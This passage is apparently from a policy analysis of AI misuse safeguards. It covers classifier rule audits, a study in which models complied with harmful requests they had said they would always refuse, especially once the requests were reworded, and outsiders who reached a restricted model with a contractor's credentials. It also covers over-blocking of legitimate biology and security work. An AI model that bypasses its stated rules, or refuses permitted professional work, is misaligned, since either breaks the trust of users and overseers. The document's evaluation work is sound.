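As one remedy, the researchers told the models how to read a rule, using methods adapted from law, such as reading it narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement, though a method that helped with one rule did not always help with another. Without such instructions, all five models leaned toward broad readings on average. If a model that labels training examples has the same tendency, a classifier trained on those labels could learn a wider ban than the drafters intended. The drafters could counter this by specifying how to read the policy.

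The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. The researchers had one model apply each rule using 12 methods of interpretation and measured disagreement among the answers on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly split). A rule requiring responses to "discourage and oppose" torture had an average disagreement of 0.265. After the researchers changed the rule to a ban on promoting or condoning torture, the average fell to 0.027. A soup recipe arguably breaks the original rule, since it does nothing to discourage torture, but it clearly complies with the new one.

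The rewrite also changed what the rule requires, because a response that remains neutral about torture now passes. Seven people reviewed the revisions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the ones the researchers selected. Even so, He and colleagues warn that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches what its author intended. A policy of blocking nothing would produce perfect agreement. An auditor should therefore recheck that the rules cover the critical steps after any rewrite.

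### Checking the training data and the classifier

An auditor can compare the training data with the written policy by hiding the labels on a sample of examples and asking readers to relabel them using only the policy. The sample should include examples for every rule, because a rule with few examples, or only blatant ones, may have little effect on the classifier even if every label is correct.

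The audit should also include the original examples, from before the developer made altered copies. In Anthropic's method, copies keep the original's label, so a mislabeled prompt with 50 copies becomes 51 errors. Copying can also introduce errors, such as when a paraphrase removes the detail that made a request dangerous and leaves a harmless question labeled as harmful.

The classifier itself needs to be tested on new requests, with results reported separately for each rule. In a combined result, good performance on a common type of request can hide failures on a rare one. If a test contains 900 requests forbidden by one rule and 100 forbidden by another, a classifier that catches 98 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second has an overall recall of 92.2 percent.

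If a classifier explains its decisions, an auditor can also use the two consistency checks from Wang and colleagues. They combine the two scores into a weighted average, but it would be better to report them separately, because a classifier that misreads the policy and then reasons correctly from that misreading can still get a fairly high average.

### Comparing stated rules with behavior

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether four AI models followed the safety rules they described. For each of 45 categories of potentially harmful requests, Mittal asked the models when they would refuse, when they would comply, and whether the framing of a request mattered. Mittal then sorted the answers into four types of rule. Absolute rules had no exceptions, conditional rules named some, adaptive rules also depended on framing, and opaque rules were too vague to test.

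In separate conversations, the models then received test prompts, including 450 clearly harmful ones, 9,000 reworded versions of them, and harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A fixed procedure predicted a response from each stated rule and compared it with the model's actual response. The study produced 47,496 observations.

| Model | Share of categories with an absolute rule | Consistency with stated rules (1 = perfect) | Refusals of harmful prompts, original wording | Refusals after rewording |
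|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

In most violations, a model complied with a kind of request it had stated it would always refuse. The four models gave the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories, or 11 percent. o4-mini's score excludes 13 categories in which its rule was opaque, often because it declined to describe one. Penalizing those categories lowers the score to 0.57.

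Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the questions. Mittal acknowledges that asking for a precise policy may push models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's stated absolute rule against religious proselytizing seems more mistaken than its behavior. The model complied with all 10 test requests, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism.

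The study also used DeepSeek-V3.1 to sort the rules and settle unclear responses. DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the four models under evaluation, although Mittal describes it as external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7 percent of its decisions about rule types, which makes a serious bias in the sorting less likely.

The percentages don't apply to separate classifiers, but the test design is more useful. A classifier has a written policy, so an auditor can read it instead of asking the classifier to state its rules, which the results suggest would be a poor method anyway. The auditor can work out what the policy requires before seeing the classifier's decision, then repeat the test with reworded requests. Rules too vague to test should count against the policy, because leaving them out would make a vague policy look better than a clear one.

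Rhodes and Singer avoided the problem of self-description by testing models against their companies' published specifications. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's strictest rules in 58 of 160 tests, or 36.2 percent. Anthropic's Haiku model broke the strictest rules in Claude's Constitution in 0 of 88 tests, and its Sonnet model did so in 3 of 87. In a subset of results that three judges scored, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 22.5 to 42.5 percent depending on the judge.

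The GPT-4o version in that test was 16 months older than the specification, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. An audit of a classifier also has to match the version of the classifier to the version of the rules, especially when the company has patched the classifier without revising its published rules.

The researchers left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant requesting content that the companies' usage policies prohibit. Almost all of them came from the companies' specifications. Rules of the kind a weapons classifier enforces are therefore the hardest for outsiders to test without the developer's permission.

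### Anthropic's ASL-3 coverage tests

In 2025 tests, the biology classifiers for Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections blocked 64.6 percent of the questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, 72.3 percent of those from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and 100 percent of those from Anthropic's internal uplift trial, a study of people planning an attack.

WMDP and VCT leave out the most hazardous questions because publishing them could help an attacker. A classifier could therefore block everything it should in both tests and still miss a critical step that neither covers.

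There is also no correct score to aim for. If 600 questions in a hypothetical set of 1,000 fall under the rules, a classifier that blocks 646 might catch all 600 and block 46 harmless ones, or catch only 400 and block 246 harmless ones. It would score 64.6 percent either way. The launch version of Fable 5's classifier, which blocked almost all biology, would presumably have scored close to 100 percent on both benchmarks.

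To interpret a score, experts would have to label each question according to the policy and report misses and false alarms separately. Benchmarks are more useful for comparing versions of a classifier. If a rewritten classifier blocked far fewer VCT questions than its predecessor, experts could examine the questions it newly allowed.

The classifier blocked every question in the internal trial, and those questions were much closer to the threat. But the public report doesn't give the number of questions. If there were 30, a classifier that misses nearly 10 percent of similar questions would still have about a 5 percent chance of blocking all of them. With 300 questions, a classifier that misses about 1 percent would have the same chance.

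Even a larger set would probably omit any route to a weapon that the company had overlooked. A stronger test would use dangerous questions from specialists who had seen neither the rules nor the company's threat model. A government laboratory could keep the questions and send them to the classifier along with harmless ones on the same subjects. The test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier came close to this, but the government specialists who supplied the example prompts had also written the indicators the classifier was based on, so the test could not reveal anything missing from their list.

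GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* argues that developers need shared benchmarks because there is no agreed way to judge these safeguards. It recommends reporting results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates. It also recommends reporting results separately for each major way of offering a model, since customers on different platforms may get different safeguards.

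### From blocked requests to prevented harm

A classifier that blocks 95 percent of dangerous questions might prevent more than 95 percent of the harm, or much less. An attacker might give up after a few refusals, or might need only one of the answers that get through.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could connect a threat model to its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper, an imaginary developer has testers attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort a successful attack takes. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how many people would attempt misuse and how far the added difficulty would deter them. The developer can update the result during deployment, for example after someone finds an easier jailbreak.

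This forces the developer to state assumptions that a recall figure leaves out, such as how much time an attacker would spend. But those assumptions largely determine the answer, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that there are no solid statistics on the risk. So for now, this kind of safety case is better for comparing safeguards than for estimating absolute risk.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a broader process. A developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. It then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that third parties collect or review the evidence.

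In the institute's summary, these steps connect the threat to the finished system's performance but don't include a separate check of the classifier's written rules. An evaluator could complete them and conclude that the safeguards miss too much without knowing whether the company needs better rules or better training data.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Outsiders have examined different parts of the path from threat model to classifier. The experts who commented on the rewrite of Fable 5's biology rules could have noticed harmless uses that the rules forbade or dangerous ones that they allowed. But Anthropic has not said who the experts were, what they criticized or which of their suggestions it adopted. Comments on the rules also cannot show whether the retrained classifier follows them.

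Government testers have had much more access. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. With these, an evaluator could compare the written policy with the monitor's decisions and see what the model would have produced without the monitor. The institute confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But the accounts of this work focus on vulnerabilities and include little about whether the policies covered the right requests.

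Government verdicts on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation viewed them favorably, but gave no figures. That view seems to conflict with the National Security Agency's reported belief that people could remove the guardrails. The two verdicts may be compatible if the agencies tested different things, but what they have made public doesn't show whether they did.

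Anthropic has since promised to notify government officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. This should improve the checks on enforcement, but checking the rules themselves would also require access to the threat model.

Anthropic's policy required it to make "a compelling case" that it had sufficiently mapped the threats. In the public version of its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic responds to that requirement with a single sentence stating that the details of its threat models are "internal only". It also documented internally how its models met the standard on other companies' platforms, but did not publish this.

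*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an independent assessment of several developers, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards against misuse and decent evidence that these were robust. Readers can therefore form a view of how hard the classifiers are to bypass, but they have no comparable evidence about whether the rules cover the steps that matter.

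### The case for secrecy and the case against it

An attacker would learn from a list of critical steps where other people are likely to fail and what to work on first. A detailed audit could be worse, because it might reveal a dangerous step that the classifier doesn't cover. Publishing the test questions would expose hazardous material and spoil the test, since a developer could train a classifier to block those questions and little else. The UK institute planned for this problem from the start. techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results.

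The first argument for openness is that the developer has a conflict of interest, since it writes the threat model, turns it into rules, tests the classifier and decides whether the result is good enough. He et al. point out that legal systems keep records of how lawmakers arrived at a text and let higher courts review how judges interpret it. The methods companies use to train models on written principles have no equivalent. A toxicologist whose work a classifier blocks can complain, but cannot see the reason for the rule or appeal to anyone outside the company.

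*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 companies' frameworks, notes that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a means of external accountability and includes them in reporting requirements. A law that holds a company to its own framework is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can check how it turned a capability tier into a set of blocked requests.

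Secrecy is much easier to justify for the threat model than for the rules. Attackers can learn roughly where a visible boundary lies by sending requests and seeing which ones the classifier blocks, though they risk losing their accounts. It is harder for them to find out which step specialists consider the hardest. Both companies have already published some of their categories, so they evidently accept making a general description of the rules public.

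Summary figures would reveal even less. Without naming any steps, a company could report what share of critical steps its rules cover, how many blocked requests fall under rules that don't address any critical step, and how well independent readers agree. An attacker who learned that coverage was 90 percent would know that a gap existed but not where it was, and the company could delay publication until it had closed it.

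Someone would still have to verify the figures against the secret material. The AI Security Institute suggests giving the full justification to relevant third parties for criticism and publishing a version, redacted if necessary. This review would be of limited use unless the reviewers could see the threat model as well as the classifier, and could say publicly that they disagree with the company even when they cannot publicly explain why. The reviewers should also choose which steps and rules to examine, because a company that selected the sample could leave out the ones it was least sure about.

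## Different rules for different users

Anthropic and OpenAI verify some users' identities in advance and apply looser rules to those they approve. A hired tester can then get help with a request that the classifier would block for an unknown user.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to two requests from users with different levels of access. The first asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, which a defender could use to check that a fix works. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary user or offers something safer, but it writes the demonstration for a user OpenAI has approved. The second asks the model to try the attack on a live server. GPT-5.5 refuses even the approved user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, writes the tool for the attack.

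The second request names a server but includes no evidence that its owner agreed to the test. Verification gives OpenAI better information about who is asking, but a qualified security tester can still attack a system without permission. To guard against this, OpenAI relies largely on the user's agreement to its rules and on monitoring.

### How good vetting has to be

Vetting users can change whether a request should be blocked. Suppose 5,000 people send the same request and one of them is an attacker. If, as in the safety-margin calculation, helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate user, a request should be blocked when its chance of causing harm exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Here the chance is 1 in 5,000, so a rule based on the text alone should block everyone.

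Suppose all 5,000 apply for approval, and the company accepts 80 percent of honest applicants but only 2 percent of attackers. The chance that an approved user is an attacker falls to about 1 in 200,000, which is low enough for the company to answer. Rejecting about 60 percent of attackers would be enough to justify answering this request. For a request 100 times as dangerous, the company would have to reject about 99.6 percent, which is a good reason to demand more evidence for higher levels of access.

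Among the roughly 1,000 people the company turned away, the chance that a given person is dishonest rises to about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of them are honest, but the company now has a stronger reason to block them than before. The change would be smaller in practice because many honest users never apply.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic applies different rules to different users of Fable and Mythos, which share one underlying model. At the June 2026 launch, it gave a small group of defenders access to Mythos 5 with only the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity safeguards in place.

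The pairing lets Anthropic release a model widely before it can tell legitimate users from dangerous ones by their requests. However, the public version contains the abilities Anthropic wants to restrict. Anthropic says Fable 5 offers attackers no unique offensive capabilities, but that is true only while its safeguards work.

OpenAI also loosens the classifiers for approved users, and it trains separate cybersecurity models. It trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. The separate training matters because switching off a classifier for one customer doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model itself.

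### Anthropic's verification programs

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organizations that secure critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The program started with about 50 participants and added 150 in June, including companies in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access.

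A much wider group can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. The program originally offered one level of reduced safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Since October, it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
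| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking and ranking vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations whose testers do offensive work | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development and building offensive tools | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Testing those systems and researching the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

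Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply registration details and describe their work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of offensive expertise. An established testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. An internal team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

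Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. These prohibitions mostly cover outcomes, whereas much of Anthropic's July list of prohibited uses covered techniques, such as developing malware. Offensive tools can closely resemble malware, so Red Team Access may allow some work that the July rules blocked for everyone.

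No tier turns off all the classifiers. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks and model refusals during permitted work. Its biology safeguards also stay on in every tier, which makes sense because a record of testing networks isn't evidence that someone can safely handle a virus.

Biologists have waited longer for access. In August, while Fable still blocked professional biology, Anthropic was setting up an access program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program was invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the program as recently expanded and open to applications.

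OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before giving them a less restricted service. The rules it published in 2025 still prohibit everyone from getting help that falls under its bioweapons category.

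### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organizations. By April, it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorized attacks, such as penetration testing.

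Approval for Blue doesn't loosen the rules on every model, as OpenAI's guide to the program makes clear.

| Models | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialized cybersecurity models | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with extra approval for some models |

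Individuals can apply only for Blue, which requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Blue users still face the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as users who haven't completed these steps. In September, OpenAI said Blue users would get access to Astra for advanced security work after an initial group of testers. By late November, it was still working on this. Anthropic is less restrictive, since individuals with Defense Access can use Mythos.

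Even the highest level of approval has limits. When OpenAI described its approved-user rules for GPT-5.5 in May, its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for staying hidden or keeping access after a break-in. Approved Daybreak users keep the standard safeguards until they turn on the looser rules.

OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of potentially risky cybersecurity requests from these accounts. OpenAI has also given the systems that monitor them more context, which should help detect an attack spread over several conversations.

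Setting rules by account risk allows OpenAI to restrict suspicious users without imposing the same limits on everyone. But OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement what makes an account higher risk or how a user could contest the label. A security researcher could be labeled higher risk for asking questions the job requires. An attacker who has been labeled might also avoid the restrictions by opening a new account.

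### Stolen credentials and insiders

Once a company lifts its classifiers for trusted users, an attacker may need only a stolen password or a dishonest employee instead of a jailbreak. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered an attacker who gained approval or stole a customer's API key, the code that software uses to reach the model. The company thought this unlikely because it vetted exempt users by hand, monitored what they did and watched for leaked keys.

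In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a similar route. Members of a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg. They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices.

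The group had reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The incident is evidence of a failure to control access. It happened through a supplier, so even perfect vetting of Anthropic's customers would not have prevented it.

The risk grows with the number of approved organizations. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of its access. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 5 percent with 50 organizations, 18 percent with 200 and 86 percent with 2,000. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in September. A breach need not lead to harm, but a program of that size has to be able to detect misuse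 after approval.

Both companies have responded with tighter account security. OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key by October 1. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in for Defense Access and stop allowing long-lived API keys. Its two higher tiers already require background checks and organization-controlled devices. These measures make stolen credentials less useful but do much less to stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

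Companies that reduce safeguards for trusted users depend on monitoring. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed reduced safeguards only if other controls, such as keeping records of what trusted users did, gave "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic now retains all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, and it normally requires members of its cybersecurity program to let it keep their data. Some organizations have exemptions, and Anthropic is developing a way for others to store the data themselves. Until that is available, a security firm with confidential client code may have to choose between keeping the code from outsiders and using the model.

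Published approval figures don't show how well the vetting works. The guides to both cybersecurity programs omit how many applicants the companies reject and how often approved users break the rules. A company could measure part of its vetting's accuracy by having testers submit false applications, as banks and employers sometimes do to test their own checks, and by asking independent reviewers to reconsider a sample of rejections. Approved false applications would be equivalent to a classifier's misses, and mistaken rejections to its false positives.

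### Who has trouble qualifying

Independent researchers can do some of the same work as large firms, but neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers. An individual who needs to develop an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious may have to join or form an organization first. To qualify, a small testing firm without an accreditation or a recent public credit must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. These requirements are sensible signs of experience, but they favor people already established in the industry.

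Delays add to the burden. Anthropic says demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target, though applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Someone responding to a break-in may need access in less than two days.

A defender's location can also count against it. In an October version of its program guide, Anthropic said it considered an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could make the organization hand over access. This is reasonable where a government can force local companies to cooperate, but even a trustworthy hospital security team could lose access because of its government's powers. The US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access may be another obstacle for foreign organizations that need the highest tier. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make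 more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might repurpose the model's abilities. But OpenAI lists defense and law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's users, so it could accept an applicant as a suitable defender even if Anthropic saw the same applicant as a risk.

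Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from powerful models without releasing them to the general public. The companies therefore have a commercial interest in whom they approve, although neither a large contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak.

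OpenAI accepts part of the objection. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wants to use clear, objective criteria and automate more decisions over time. That would help with basic identity checks, but the company also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which leaves much to judgment and may favor large firms. In September, it committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and other support for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States.

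Anthropic has tried to reach more defenders by giving them Claude Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes when a user can steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which approved security firms use OpenAI's models on behalf of their customers but keep the access to themselves.

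This is probably the best option for a water company that wants its software fixed and has no security researchers of its own. It carries some risk, because a detailed report of a flaw in widely used software would also help an attacker. Anthropic therefore needs to ensure that customers scan only code they own. This option does little for an independent researcher who needs to ask questions that nobody designed a product to answer.

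## How the rules change as capability tiers rise

When a model reaches a higher capability tier, its developer has to worry about different people. Anthropic's lower tier for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training, while its higher tier concerns well-resourced teams. These teams need different help than people with basic training do, so a company cannot adapt to the higher tier just by enforcing its old rules more strictly.

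### From teaching novices to assisting experts

Suppose a classifier stops novices from getting laboratory instructions for known pathogens. Lowering its cutoff would block more students' questions about those pathogens. But it might still allow a specialist's question about how altering a protein would change its function, because the rules don't cover that subject. To stop the specialist, the developer has to add new subjects to the rules, many of which are part of ordinary professional work.

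Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on very different subject matter for each tier. For the lower tier, it tested whether the model could plan how to acquire a virus, answer questions about virology, and design DNA that would get past suppliers' screening. For the higher tier, it worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, to test the model on designing RNA sequences and predicting how altered viral shells would behave. Dyno had already given the RNA task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. A classifier that blocked everything resembling the higher-tier tasks would block much of Dyno's own work.

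The value of an answer also depends on who receives it. Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means help comparable to a junior specialist's, 2 means help that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. Help at level 1 could matter a great deal to a novice but hardly at all to an expert. The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2, and none of the experts gave it a 4.

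Experts can also get more from a flawed answer. Reviewers found that the model made overconfident plans and some errors of scale, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these mistakes. An ambitious but faulty plan might waste a novice's time but still give a specialist something to correct and use.

A trained scientist working outside their own field falls between the novice and the specialist. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models and planned a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise is weak evidence of how much the model helped, because it had only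 five teams and no group working without the model. It does suggest that rules written for complete beginners would miss an important group.

The following table infers from the tier definitions and these tests how the value of different kinds of help might change.

| Kind of help | Value to a novice | Value to an expert team | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory instruction | High | Low | Students and new technicians |
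| Finding out why an experiment failed | High, if the novice can describe the problem | Moderate | Almost every laboratory |
| Choosing between research approaches | Limited without the skill to carry them out | High | Research leaders and drug developers |
| Predicting how a change to a molecule alters its function | Low | High | Drug and gene therapy developers |

A higher tier adds new rules and keeps the earlier ones. Novices can still use the more capable model, so the company has to keep blocking the instruction they need while also restricting advanced research.

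Anthropic widened its rules in this way before any of its models had reached the higher tier, CB-2. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, partly because the model was weak at generating original ideas and judging strategy. It still kept the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, which restrict dual-use biology research, citing the model's advanced abilities. This is a reasonable precaution because it is hard to tell when a model reaches a tier, but it means outsiders cannot work out a model's rules from its tier.

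### What "and" and "or" do to a threshold

Anthropic (2024) set a single threshold for CBRN weapons in the October 2024 version of its scaling policy. A model would reach it by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic kept "create/obtain and deploy" in the summary table but wrote "obtaining, producing, or deploying" in the appendix of full definitions.

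Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report also uses both wordings. It quotes the definition with "or", then gives the company's goal as obstructing the most likely ways AI could help individuals "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon.

| Document | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy, October 2024, summary | People with basic technical backgrounds | "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons |
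| Scaling policy, May 2025, summary | The same | The same |
| Scaling policy, May 2025, full definition | People with basic STEM backgrounds | "obtaining, producing, or deploying" CBRN weapons |
| Safeguards report, May 2025, stated goal | Individuals | "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons |
| Fable 5.1 system card, September 2026, summary | Someone with a basic technical background | "synthesize a known weapon" |
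| Fable 5.1 system card, September 2026, full definition | People with basic technical backgrounds | "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |

Read literally, the version with "or" covers more than the version with "and", because it would include a model that helped only with deploying a weapon.

The difference is smaller if "create/obtain and deploy" describes what the attacker achieves rather than every step where the model helps. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of producing a weapon and a 50 percent chance of deploying it once produced, for an overall chance of 0.5 percent. A model that raises the chance of production to 20 percent raises the overall chance to 10 percent, so it greatly helps the novice create and deploy a weapon without giving any advice on deployment. A model that instead raises the chance of deployment to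 90 percent raises the overall chance only to 0.9 percent. Its help with deployment might satisfy "create/obtain or deploy", but it barely changes what the novice can achieve.

Anthropic describes the table in its 2025 policy as a summary, so the appendix's "or" presumably takes precedence. The company doesn't explain why the wording differs, but loose paraphrasing is more likely than a deliberate change. The practical scope may not depend on either word, because Anthropic also kept a confidential list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to apply stronger protections.

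Classifier rules need to join activities with "or", even when the capability threshold joins them with "and". A threshold concerns everything a model can do, but a classifier evaluates one conversation at a time. A drafter who copied "create/obtain and deploy" into a classifier policy could therefore leave a serious gap, because an attacker could ask about production and deployment in separate conversations. The 2025 chemical-weapons constitution avoids this by listing the activities separately.

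The shorter summary in the 2026 system card carries a similar risk. It mentions only synthesizing a known weapon, so someone who wrote rules from it alone could leave out deployment.

### From state programs to novel weapons

In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. Under the full definition, such a model would bring a team with the skills of newly qualified biologists close to the level of a world-class state program. It could do this by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, or lowering technical barriers.

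By September 2026, the company had redefined its tiers. CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic training, while CB-2 covers novel weapons and well-resourced teams, whether or not they work for a state.

A state program that uses a model to speed up production of a known weapon fits the 2025 state-program threshold but neither of the new ones, because its scientists have more than basic training and the weapon isn't novel. OpenAI's tiers leave a similar gap, so the company added a pathway for experts to its threat model. A model able to help a state program would probably also help novices enough to reach CB-1. But rules based on CB-1 would focus on what novices need, and the program might need different help. Anthropic's expanded safeguards on research biology probably cover much of that help, although the tiers' wording includes no reason to cover it.

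Anthropic has also changed the definition of the higher tier since it introduced the new scheme. According to its log of policy updates, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026, to make it "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Fable 5, a major release. The timing deserves scrutiny, but it doesn't by itself show that the company changed the threshold to suit the model.

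### How the cybersecurity rules changed

OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity differ mainly in how much the model can do alone. At High, a model removes obstacles for human attackers, so rules can focus on the technical steps those attackers would ask about. At Critical, a model may be able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. A short request with no technical detail could start one, so the classifier has to judge what the model does as well as what the user asks.

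Most of the changes OpenAI has described for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, concern access, such as stricter rules for accounts it considers higher risk. They show who gets which rules, but not whether the list of blocked tasks differs between the two levels.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity and listed it as a capability to keep assessing. The company now has two tiers for it. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful help using known techniques but still depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said the model was getting closer to Tier 2. Fable 5 was less capable overall, so the rules probably changed between the two models without a change of tier.

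| Version | What changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Wider safety margin than for any earlier Anthropic model | More harmless requests blocked |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | New classifier to block the technique Amazon reported | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Users may search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs | About 60 percent fewer false positives |
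| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Exploit generation and penetration testing still blocked | About 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 |

#### Allowing searches for flaws but not exploits

The most important change in Fable 5.1's rules is that Anthropic now lets everyone search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities. It already allowed this with Claude Opus 5, because people who have the source code are more likely to be defenders. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that companies usually distribute, because it considers this more often an offensive technique. Exploit development, which turns a vulnerability into a working attack, remains in the high-risk category and is off limits to general users.

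In July, Anthropic had divided vulnerability searches by uplift, aiming to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. The new test is much easier to apply, because a classifier can usually detect whether a user has supplied source code or a compiled program but can't determine what every other model would have found.

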